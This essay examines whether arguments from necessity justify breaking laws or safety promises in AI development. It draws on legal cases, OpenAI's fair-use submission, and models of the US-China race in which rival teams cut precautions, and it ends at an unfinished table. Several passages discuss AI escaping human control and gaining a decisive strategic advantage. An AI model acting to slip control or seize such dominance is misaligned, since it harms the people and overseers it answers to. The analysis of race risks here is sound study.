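# Arguments from necessity in AI development and when they justify breaking norms

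## What an argument from necessity claims

An argument from necessity is a claim that breaking a rule is permissible, or even required, because nothing else will prevent a greater harm. Both people who build artificial intelligence and people who want to stop it make such arguments.

A prominent example is the proposals for a national AI plan that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent to the White House on 13 March 2025. In them, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, discussed fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. He wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over", and that both America and what he called democratic AI would lose.

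OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training data are the texts and other material from which a model learns. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) explains that a developer collects a vast amount of content, copies it, and converts the copies into numbers from which the model learns the statistical patterns of language. Copyright is at issue because of the copying. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. By Lehane's rule of thumb, a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources, which helps explain why developers always want more data and compute.

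*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development in order to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that can do most of the tasks people do. According to Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, some people expect being first to matter greatly because once AI systems do AI research, even a small lead could compound until nobody can catch up.

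### The argument in numbered form

Written out in full, an argument from necessity runs like this:

1. A grave harm threatens.
2. This act would avert it.
3. No lawful alternative would avert it.
4. The act does less harm than it averts.
5. Therefore the actor may break the norm.

A norm here is any rule the act would break, from a statute to a company's own promise. A lawful alternative is a way of averting the harm that breaks no rule, even if it is slower or more expensive. Including more expensive options matters in AI, where people often say something was impossible when they mean it was expensive.

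Lehane states the harm outright when he writes that applying fair use to AI is "a matter of national security", but he is less clear about who would be harmed. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes a country's self-interested reasons to race from moral reasons, which, if everyone's interests count, depend on that country's victory being much better for the world. An argument from necessity needs a moral reason because it asks other people, here copyright owners, to accept a loss. "America loses" does not by itself give them a moral reason to do so. The appeal to democratic AI might, if the difference between an American and a Chinese victory is as large as Lehane supposes.

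Lehane's sentence supplies only part of premise 2, because it makes access to data a condition of winning, which is weaker than claiming that access would secure the win. Elsewhere in the submission he lists other Chinese advantages, among them the state's ability to marshal energy, talent and money quickly, and these might decide the race whatever American courts do about copyright. A defender can fairly reply that improving the odds is enough, but then the weighing in premise 4 has to change as well. If the act lowers the probability of a harm H from p to q, it averts an expected harm of (p − q) × H, and its own harm has to be smaller than that. If copying cut the chance of defeat from 50 to 45 per cent, for example, it would avert a twentieth of the harm of defeat, and only that twentieth could be weighed against the loss to authors and publishers.

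In the copyright chapter, Lehane does not discuss lawful alternatives such as paying owners for licences. He does ask for more access to government-held data, a partial substitute that he thought particularly important if copyright rules came to restrict what companies could use. When the Justice Department backed OpenAI in court in September 2026, it took "no position" on whether a licensing regime was financially or logistically feasible. It wrote that compulsory payment would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. A disadvantage is a lesser harm than a lost race, and a lawful alternative could exist even if paying for it put companies at a disadvantage. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, says that there is such an alternative. Its spokesman said AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI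 in New York Times' copyright case* (2026).

Lehane defends premise 4 by counting almost no harm from the act itself. Training, he wrote, creates something new "without eroding the commercial value" of existing works. The Justice Department was more guarded, and argued that the public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm". Neither counted the dangers of the race itself, which should also be weighed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. When the feared harm is large enough, the harm from nearly any act can look small by comparison, so much of the argument's strength depends on how well the speaker has supported premise 1.

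Lehane's submission contains much of the material for an argument from necessity, but he never concluded that OpenAI may break copyright law. He wrote that training is already lawful and asked the government to help keep it so.

### Claims that resemble it

One of those claims is a request to change or preserve a rule. Besides his copyright proposals, Lehane asked for relief from state AI laws, at a time when state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for new energy projects. Politicians argue in the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls what officials and companies bring about through such appeals to national security "Regulation Sacrifice", and quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".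 These changes may be good or bad policy, but a person who asks for a waiver leaves the decision to someone else, and a company that gets one breaks no rule by using it. Such a request is lobbying if the company would comply with a refusal, and the company needs an argument from necessity only if it would go ahead anyway.

Lehane's other claim is that the rule does not forbid what OpenAI does. Under the copyright statute, a fair use is "not an infringement". Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. If OpenAI is right, it has broken no norm and has nothing to justify. The question was still before a federal judge in Manhattan, along with 56 outside briefs, when Hendrix reported on the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). A fair use defence can resemble a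 necessity defence because both can involve weighing good against harm. The Supreme Court has said that courts may consider the public benefits of the copying when they assess its effect on the market. Necessity becomes relevant only if the fair use decision goes against the copier. A company can consistently argue both that it did not infringe and that any infringement was necessary, but evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

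In its strongest form, a claim of inevitability undermines an argument from necessity, because no act can avert an outcome that will happen regardless. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes companies and countries as caught in an arms race whose incentives make it "impossible to unilaterally apply the brakes". Developers usually mean the narrower claim that somebody will build very powerful AI and that it matters who does. The harm to avert is then a worse builder getting there first, and developers need evidence of how the builders differ to show that this harm is real. Inevitability can also be relevant to premise 4. If a rival would do the same damage anyway, a developer that does it first adds less to the total, but this doesn't show that the act prevents anything.

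Other arguments claim that the benefits are large. In October 2026 OpenAI published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone", with excerpts from 20 court filings supporting its position (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Legal writers sometimes describe necessity in similar terms. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* describes a defence, recognised in most twentieth-century criminal codes, for cases where breaking the law does more good than harm. Its example, though, is someone who takes a neighbour's car without permission to get a sick child to hospital. Taking the same car to get to an interview for a well-paid job might also do more good than harm, but hardly anyone would call it necessary.

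A benefit is hard to distinguish from an averted harm when the benefit is a cure. People who die waiting for a medicine that AI could have found sooner have suffered a harm, and a developer may include that harm in an argument from necessity. The developer then has to show that the particular norm-breaking act would bring the medicine sooner, and that no lawful route would.

Vague talk about "AI" makes it easier to conflate all these claims. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the word covers so many different systems and business arrangements that it encourages "AI exceptionalism", the idea that the technology is novel enough to warrant liability waivers and deferred accountability. The paper claims that people routinely invoke this idea to justify weakening or suspending ordinary legal obligations. The numbered form offers some protection against this vagueness because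 filling it in requires naming a particular act and a particular rule.

### Justification and excuse

Someone who has broken a rule can offer a justification, arguing that the act was the right thing to do in the circumstances, or an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but arguing that they don't deserve blame for it.

*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) adapts a well-known case from Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a surprise blizzard deep in the mountains will die without shelter, so she breaks a window to get into an unoccupied cabin, and she survives. Nearly everyone agrees that she acted permissibly, so she has a justification. If there had been an unlocked public shelter beside the cabin and the hiker, confused by the cold, had smashed the cabin window anyway, she would have acted wrongly, because she had a lawful alternative. Few people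 would blame her, given the state she was in, so she would have an excuse but not a justification.

Philosophers disagree about why the hiker in the original case acted permissibly, and the disagreement matches the one over fair use. Some hold that the owner's property right contains an unstated exception for people whose lives are at stake, so it never applied to her. Others hold that the right did apply but her survival overrode it, which would explain why she still seems to owe the owner a new window. Someone who argues from necessity, as set out above, takes the second view, admitting that the act broke a norm and giving a reason meant to outweigh it.

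If the hiker has a justification, so does anyone else in her position, and a passer-by may help her break the glass. If she has only an excuse, it covers her alone because it rests on her failure of judgement, and a clear-headed passer-by should point her to the shelter. Developers who say that competition left them no choice often sound as if they are offering an excuse, like someone acting under threat. That defence is hard for a company to establish, because a frontier developer plans its training runs in advance and can ask its lawyers what the law requires. If its argument works at all, it probably has to work as a justification.

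A person who reasonably but wrongly believes she is choosing the lesser evil may still be able to plead necessity in law, though legal theorists disagree about whether a justification depends on the facts or on the actor's reasons. This disagreement matters for AI because most claims about the AI race are forecasts, and a developer may have to act years before anyone knows whether those forecasts were right.

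### The norms at stake

The rules that people propose to break in AI development fall into several kinds:

- laws, such as copyright statutes, environmental rules and safety regulations;
- contracts, such as a data licence or a website's terms of use;
- published commitments, such as the voluntary policies in which, as Amadori and colleagues note, Anthropic and OpenAI name bioweapons and cyberweapons as red lines;
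- professional standards, such as an engineering norm of testing a system before releasing it;
- moral rules, such as those against deceiving people or exposing them to serious risks without their consent.

One act can break several norms at once. A developer that copies a newspaper's archive from behind a paywall might infringe copyright, breach the site's terms and go back on its own stated policy, and a defence to one complaint may not work against the others. The legislature that passed a statute may have considered the emergency and written exceptions for it, so anyone who pleads necessity for breaking the statute has to show that lawmakers left the question open. A contract binds the developer to a particular party, who can agree to release it or accept payment instead, so the developer has to explain why it did not ask.

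A published promise is an odder case because the company can often rewrite it without breaking any law. The company then owes its defence mainly to those who relied on the promise, such as employees, customers and governments that held off from regulating. A promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most when the company is under pressure to release it, and a rival's progress is the most predictable source of that pressure. If the company, unlike the hiker, could foresee the pressure when it made the promise, the pressure is a weak reason for breaking it.

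The premises of the numbered argument give four conditions that any such defence must meet: the danger is real, the act would avert it, no lawful alternative would, and the act does less harm than the danger would. The law of necessity adds others. According to the section of *Justification* on that defence, people who negligently bring about their own choice of evils do not escape liability entirely. A driver who knowingly takes out a car with bad brakes, then swerves into a shop window to miss a pedestrian, is still liable for the window. So the rule-breaker must not have caused the emergency. The emergency must also be imminent, meaning too close for ordinary procedures to deal with. And whoever decides that the rule may be broken must be entitled to make that judgement.

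## The legal defence of necessity and its conditions

Judges worked out most of these conditions in criminal cases, and lawyers usually begin with one in which the defence failed. In July 1884 a storm sank the English yacht Mignonette far out at sea and left its crew of four in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. On the twentieth day two of the men, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed the ship's boy, Richard Parker. All three survivors ate him, though the third man, Brooks, had refused to take part in the killing. A passing ship picked them up four days later.

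At trial the jury set out the facts and asked the judges whether they amounted to murder. It found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died before them. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the Queen's Bench Division of the English High Court held unanimously that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, gave several reasons. Older legal writers had mostly used "necessity" to mean self-defence, and Parker had threatened nobody. A person sometimes has a duty to die, as a captain may in a shipwreck. The killing would also have been useless if a ship had found the men the next day, or if none had ever found them.

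That last reason is weak. Hardly anyone who acts in an emergency knows how it will end, and the jury had found that the killing probably did save the men. Coleridge made a stronger point when he asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He objected that the person who stood to gain would decide that somebody else must die. Dudley and Stephens had picked Parker, the youngest and weakest, though the jury saw no greater need to kill him than any of the others. Another judge, Grove, added that if they were justified in killing Parker, two of the three survivors could then have killed the third, and so on until one man was left.

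The court sentenced the defendants to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge had written that where the law seemed too severe on individuals, judges should declare it anyway and leave mercy to the Sovereign. He also quoted the commissioners who had prepared a draft criminal code, who were unwilling either to allow or to rule out the defence of necessity in every case. He did not himself hold that necessity could never be a defence to any crime.

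### Two American tests

American lawyers were more willing to weigh one harm against another. The *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a draft criminal code for legislatures to copy, adopted in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 3.02, headed "choice of evils", justifies conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm to himself or anyone else, if three further conditions are met. The harm avoided must be greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent, there must be no other provision that deals with the specific situation, and the legislature must not have plainly meant to exclude the defence.

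Suppose a farmer burns a strip of his neighbour's wheat to stop a wildfire from reaching a town. He has a defence of necessity because the town matters more than the wheat, he believes the burning is necessary, and the arson statute doesn't mention firebreaks. He would lose the defence if he had burned the wheat out of spite and learned of the wildfire only afterwards, or if he had burned his neighbour's house to save his own barn. He would also lose it if a statute allowed firebreaks only on a fire chief's order, because the legislature would already have dealt with his situation, or if lawmakers had considered letting landowners burn firebreaks and had plainly refused.

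If a farmer burns property to protect a town from a wildfire, the judge or jury decides which harm was greater, and his own opinion on that does not count, according to Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022). His belief that the burning was necessary counts for more. If he carelessly misread the wind and the town was never in danger, he can still use the defence against a charge of deliberate arson, but not against offences that a person can commit by carelessness. The same applies if he carelessly started the wildfire.

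Section 3.02 contains no exception for killing, so a court applying it to the Mignonette would have had to compare one death with several. It doesn't mention imminence either, but the Hawaii State Legislature inserted the word "imminent" when it copied most of the wording into its own statute, *Choice of evils*. Hoffheimer (2007), in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the states that did enact one had restricted it heavily.

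California courts recognise the defence, although no statute provides for it. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard jury instruction there, requires the defendant to prove six things, each more likely than not. Under the Model Penal Code, once there is some evidence of necessity, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In the table, the examples with case names are real and the others are invented. The courts in *Lovercamp* and *Eichorn* held only that the defendant was entitled to have a jury consider the defence.

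| Condition | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | A prisoner escapes to avoid an imminent sexual attack (*Lovercamp*, 1974) | A driver speeds to catch a flight |
| There was no adequate legal alternative | A homeless man with nowhere else to go sleeps in a park, against a city ordinance (*Eichorn*, 1998) | Protesters trespass at a nuclear missile plant and cannot show that they lacked a lawful alternative (*Weller*, 1985) |
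| The act created no greater danger than the one avoided | The prisoner slips out without hurting anyone | The prisoner sets fire to an occupied cell block to cover the escape |
| The defendant actually believed the act was necessary | A woman smells gas and breaks down her neighbours' door to wake them | A burglar breaks down the same door and by luck lets the gas out |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | The smell was strong, though it turned out to come from a harmless chemical | The woman smelled nothing and acted on a dream |
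| The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency | The woman had nothing to do with the leak | The woman had cut the gas pipe while digging in her garden |

The sixth condition can produce awkward results, since nobody would want the woman who cut the pipe to leave her neighbours asleep.

For AI, the most important difference between the two tests is how they treat mistakes. Under the Model Penal Code, a developer that honestly but carelessly overestimated a danger could still have a defence to crimes that require intent. In California it would have none, because its belief must be reasonable. Neither test separately requires that the act be likely to work (premise 2 of the numbered argument), though the word "necessary" implies it. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal trials in the western states, *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, does require the defendant to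 have reasonably anticipated that the conduct would prevent the harm.

### When lawmakers have already decided

In 1996 Californians voted to let patients use marijuana as medicine, and the Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative began supplying them, although federal law prohibited this. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the federal government sued in 1998, and the cooperative kept distributing marijuana after a court ordered it to stop. The cooperative raised medical necessity as its defence.

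The US Supreme Court rejected a necessity defence in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). Congress had put marijuana in the most restricted class of drugs, with a single exception for government-approved research. The Court took this to mean that Congress had already judged marijuana to have no medical benefits worth a further exception. According to the official summary of the case, the general rule is that the defence "cannot succeed when the legislature itself has made a determination of values".

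Under this rule, a supplier whose patients had no other effective treatment could satisfy every factual condition of necessity and still lose. The rule makes sense if the defence exists to deal with emergencies that lawmakers did not foresee. A judge who reopened a choice lawmakers had made would be rewriting the statute. California's courts take a similar approach, and refused the defence to a woman who kept dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, because state law expressly permits shelters to put cats down.

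The majority also called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides. Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two others, agreed with the result but objected to that doubt, and the Ninth Circuit still publishes its instruction. It is harder to tell when lawmakers have actually made the choice. Congress wrote the fair use exception into the copyright statute in 1976, long before anyone trained a large language model. A developer could argue that Congress never considered such training, and a publisher could answer that Congress chose a flexible exception so that courts would apply it to new cases.

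### Planned acts against a continuing danger

Courts are suspicious of necessity claims from defendants who foresaw the emergency. Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights network whose members enter farms without permission, film the conditions and remove animals that seem to need care. From July 2016 he investigated Sunrise Farms, a Californian egg producer with about 800,000 hens, and by his own account he reported it to the authorities dozens of times. On 29 May 2018 he and several hundred activists entered the farm, and some of them took chickens. The following year he advised activists who entered a duck farm. A jury convicted him of trespass and conspiracy in 2023. The judge had barred him from pleading necessity, reasoning that the defence did not cover harm to animals and that a planned action could not be a response to immediate danger.

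In *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal left the question about animals open and upheld the ruling because there had been no emergency. The judges used a dictionary definition of an emergency, which requires the circumstances to be unforeseen. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian, trained volunteers and timed both actions around a conference, and Hsiung had said that "these were not hasty decisions". The judges also noted that anyone in California who believes cruelty is taking place can swear a complaint before a magistrate, who can send officers to search the premises. There was no evidence that Hsiung had used this lawful alternative.

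The reasoning about planning is open to objection. The activists' preparation shows that they foresaw the harm, but a hen dying of thirst on 29 May was in danger that day no matter how long anyone had known about the farm. Careful planning also tends to make an unlawful act safer. In *Lovercamp*, the judges had accepted that a prisoner with a history of futile complaints need not complain again. The unused complaint procedure is the better ground for the decision. Someone who has known about a danger for nearly two years has had that long to try lawful remedies, so lengthy preparation counts against a necessity plea mainly as evidence that alternatives existed.

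Courts elsewhere have been more willing to allow the defence for slow dangers. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that a climate protester who had stood on railway tracks could present a necessity defence to a jury. The California judges wrote that they disagreed with that decision to the extent that it conflicted with California law, which also covers the Stop AI protesters who blocked OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. A frontier developer that plans a training run months ahead would face the same difficulty if it pleaded necessity for its actions during the run.

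Hsiung won on another point. He had obtained written opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor that necessity would protect the rescuers. Two of his convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, required specific intent, which someone who honestly believes he is acting lawfully may lack. The court held that the jury should have heard about the opinions, reversed those two convictions and sent the charges back for a possible retrial. It upheld the third conviction, for refusing to leave the property, because a mistake about the law is no defence to that offence.

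An honest belief in necessity can therefore defeat some charges even when the act was not necessary. But Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, warned that a legal opinion written to reach a desired result would probably undermine a claim of good faith. A company would face the same doubt if its lawyers had advised that a national emergency permitted some crime, and the advice would help only against charges that depend on intent.

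### The rule for states

Governments plead necessity too, often for breaking a treaty. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The act must be the state's only way to protect one of its essential interests from grave and imminent danger. It must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the state may not plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation itself excludes the plea. The laws of war generally exclude it because they are meant for emergencies, as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out.

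The British government probably met the conditions when it bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. It bombed the ship after other methods had failed, to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast, and no state protested.

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case shows how strictly judges read the same conditions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989, pleading a "state of ecological necessity" because it feared for the wetlands along the river and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The International Court of Justice decided the case in 1997, using an earlier draft of Article 25. It readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected the rest of Hungary's plea.

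The judges held that Hungary had not established a peril. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after part of the system was finished. The court decided that neither serious uncertainty nor "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was enough. It did allow that a distant harm can count as imminent once it is shown to be certain and inevitable.

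Hungary also had alternatives. It could have dumped gravel in the river to offset erosion of the bed, and it could have treated river water for Budapest to drink. The court acknowledged that treating the water would have cost more, but held that the cost was not decisive. The judges also concluded that even if there had been a real state of necessity, Hungary could not rely on it, because Hungary had helped to cause it. Hungary had signed the treaty after years of technical studies, had asked for slower work in 1983 and faster work in early 1989, and had stopped work three months after that.

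Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the court failed to apply the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before they act against serious harm. The criticism has force where the damage would be irreversible, because a state that has to prove the peril first may be too late to avert it. But Hungary's caution also made its treaty partner bear some of the consequences, and a partner can reasonably expect stronger grounds than a worry. People who plead necessity over AI similarly rely on forecasts, and few forecasters would call a catastrophe or a lost race certain and inevitable.

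### Justification or excuse

The Model Penal Code calls a choice of evils "justifiable", which treats the person who makes it as having done the right thing. The Supreme Court of Canada took the opposite view in *Perka v. The Queen* (1984). A crew was shipping cannabis from Colombia towards Alaska when engine trouble and bad weather drove them to the coast of Vancouver Island, where they ran aground and unloaded the cargo. They were charged with importing drugs and pleaded necessity. A jury acquitted them, but the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not properly told the jury to consider whether the crew had a lawful alternative.

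Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, held that necessity can excuse a crime but not justify it. If it could justify crimes, he reasoned, people could break any law that conflicted with what they took to be a higher value, and judges would have to decide whether their values were better than the legislature's. An excuse avoids this because the court still treats the act as wrong, but accepts that the accused had no real choice, since any normal person would have done the same under that pressure. Dickson called such acts morally involuntary. Bertha Wilson agreed with the result but thought that necessity could sometimes justify an act, when the accused broke one legal duty to perform another.

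Dickson's account fits the drug smugglers better than it fits the farmer with the firebreak. The farmer might decide calmly to burn the wheat, and most people would be grateful. The Model Penal Code deals with pressure separately, under duress, which requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A defendant who fails to establish one defence may still rely on the other. Other authorities fall in between. The Ninth Circuit's instruction says necessity "legally excuses" a crime, while California's courts call it a policy decision not to punish someone whose crime the prosecution has proved.

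Which version of the defence applies matters to AI developers, because a company that plans its training runs in advance could hardly show that it had no real choice, as *Perka* requires. Duress would not help either, since a rival's faster progress isn't a threat of unlawful force. The developer's best hope is the Model Penal Code's version, which doesn't require it to show that it was overwhelmed. However, a judge or jury will check its comparison of the harms.

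### Companies, civil wrongs and broken promises

Companies can commit crimes, and in principle they can plead necessity. Under the Model Penal Code, a corporation is liable for a crime that its board or a senior manager authorised, and the word "actor" can include a corporation. Judges would still have to adapt conditions developed for castaways and prisoners. For example, the tests depend on what the defendant believed, and a company's executives may disagree about whether an emergency exists.

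A criminal verdict also doesn't settle whether the act was morally wrong or whether the victim has a claim. Judges sometimes refuse the defence for reasons that concern their own role, such as deference to the legislature, so its failure doesn't show that the act was wrong. The California judges in *Weller* mentioned the Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved people escape, and accepted that history may come to see some unlawful acts as necessary. They added that those who break the law must be ready to bear the consequences in the meantime. When the defence succeeds, the victim may still have a claim, since section 3.01 of the Model Penal Code doesn't affect civil remedies and the International Law Commission left open whether compensation is due.

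Most disputes about training data are civil cases, in which a court decides who should bear a loss. Civil law has its own necessity rules for people who enter or use someone else's property in an emergency, as the hiker in the cabin did. American copyright law has no general necessity defence, and courts weigh public benefit within fair use, so one can't predict the outcome of a copyright case from the criminal tests. Those tests are more useful for judging the developer's conduct, by asking whether the danger was established and what lawful means the developer tried.

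The Danube case is a better guide to broken promises than any of the criminal cases, because a treaty is a promise between organisations that have advisers and time to think. The questions the judges put to Hungary apply to a company with little change: whether it knew of the risk when it made the promise, whether it could have renegotiated, and whether the danger was established, or only feared, when it broke the promise. Hungary had to answer to a court, but a company that breaks a published safety commitment often does not, so it decides for itself whether the emergency was real. Coleridge objected to that arrangement in 1884.

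## The danger of a rival getting there first

People in AI most often cite a rival's victory as the emergency, and the rival is nearly always China. Anyone who argues necessity on this basis has to show that the victory would be a grave harm and that racing would prevent it. Hungary failed at the first step in the Danube case because its government could not establish the danger it feared.

### The case for racing

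Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, about a year after AGI. He wrote that if this happened fast, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues), because the leader's forces would outclass all others, including nuclear deterrents. He thought China was still a serious contender. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he feared that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

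Officials and company leaders have made similar claims. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

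*Against racing to AGI* sets out four assumptions behind these statements before attacking the conclusion:

1. AGI, or something close to it, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing, or probably will.

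Many people who want to race also accept that AI might escape human control. Some argue that researchers can learn to control very capable systems only by studying them and using them to work on the problem, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a "healthy lead" could use some of it for safety work at the critical moment. This is the most attractive form of the argument, because it gives people outside the winning country a reason to want that country to win.

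### Whether winning would remove the danger

The second assumption is open to doubt. Racers tend to imagine that, at some level of AI capability, being one level ahead of a rival is enough to dominate it. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that dominance might instead require being at, say, level 30 while the rival is at level 15, and that a rival has several ways to prevent such a gap. It could steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Observers generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop the best-resourced states. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

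Racers can reply that a small lead would compound in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The paper answers that an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that had lost control could not dominate anyone. This makes winning less valuable, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears losing, because even a modest chance of permanent subjugation is a grave danger.

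The paper's argument about safety research is stronger. If a race doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are useful only if someone can stop when the results are bad. Technical success would also leave some dangers in place. A group that controlled an obedient AGI might misuse it, a frightened rival might start a war, and people might gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Solving these problems takes laws and agreements, and a race leaves little time to make them.

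Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the racers nearly everything and argue that their own assumptions make racing reckless. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, none of them comforting:

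- China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the data centres, energy and staff it would need.
- China might expect to win, but that would mean a race too close to leave any time for safety.

A rival's spying makes matters worse for the leader, because if it works the rival keeps up, and if it fails the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would be hardest to control during the sudden jump in capability needed to overwhelm other militaries. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would hold the same advantage over their own country and might end the democracy it was meant to defend.

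The triple-risk paper is less sure about war. It doubts that leaders would attack a nuclear power over a technology that many of them still regard as science fiction, though it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A racer could also avoid Katzke and Futerman's argument by claiming only that the winner would be somewhat stronger. But a smaller advantage would make losing less harmful, and an argument from necessity works only if the harm of losing is large.

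Even with a healthy lead, someone has to decide to use it for safety. The triple-risk paper points out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. OpenAI's record is not encouraging either. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but according to press reports it never kept the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

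### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why careful teams might still cut corners. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

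A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops cutting safety when *se*/μ equals 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With more teams in the race, each expects to win less often, so each has less to lose by making its own wins more dangerous.

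Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It will do this if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value it places on letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level to at most Δ/*e*, which allows full precautions when its lead is long but almost none when the race is close.

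The table applies the model's formulas to the case where μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows that it is weak or that a rival is close has a reason to gamble. However, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows what μ or *e* would be in the real race.

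One result is that when no team knows anyone's capability, all *n* teams settle on the same safety level, and each wins 1/*n* of the time, just as it would if all had taken full precautions. Each team could defend cutting corners as necessary by truthfully saying that it would have fallen behind if it alone had been more careful. But because they all cut corners, none gained an advantage, and a disaster became more likely.

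### When racing beats holding back

A country deciding whether to race has to compare two dangers, defeat and loss of control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defeat counts as 100 units of harm and loss of control as 300, whoever causes it. A country that races alone has a 10 per cent chance of losing control and otherwise wins. If both countries race, the chance that one of them loses control is 20 per cent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If neither races, neither harm occurs. The expected harm to the country making the choice is then:

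| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
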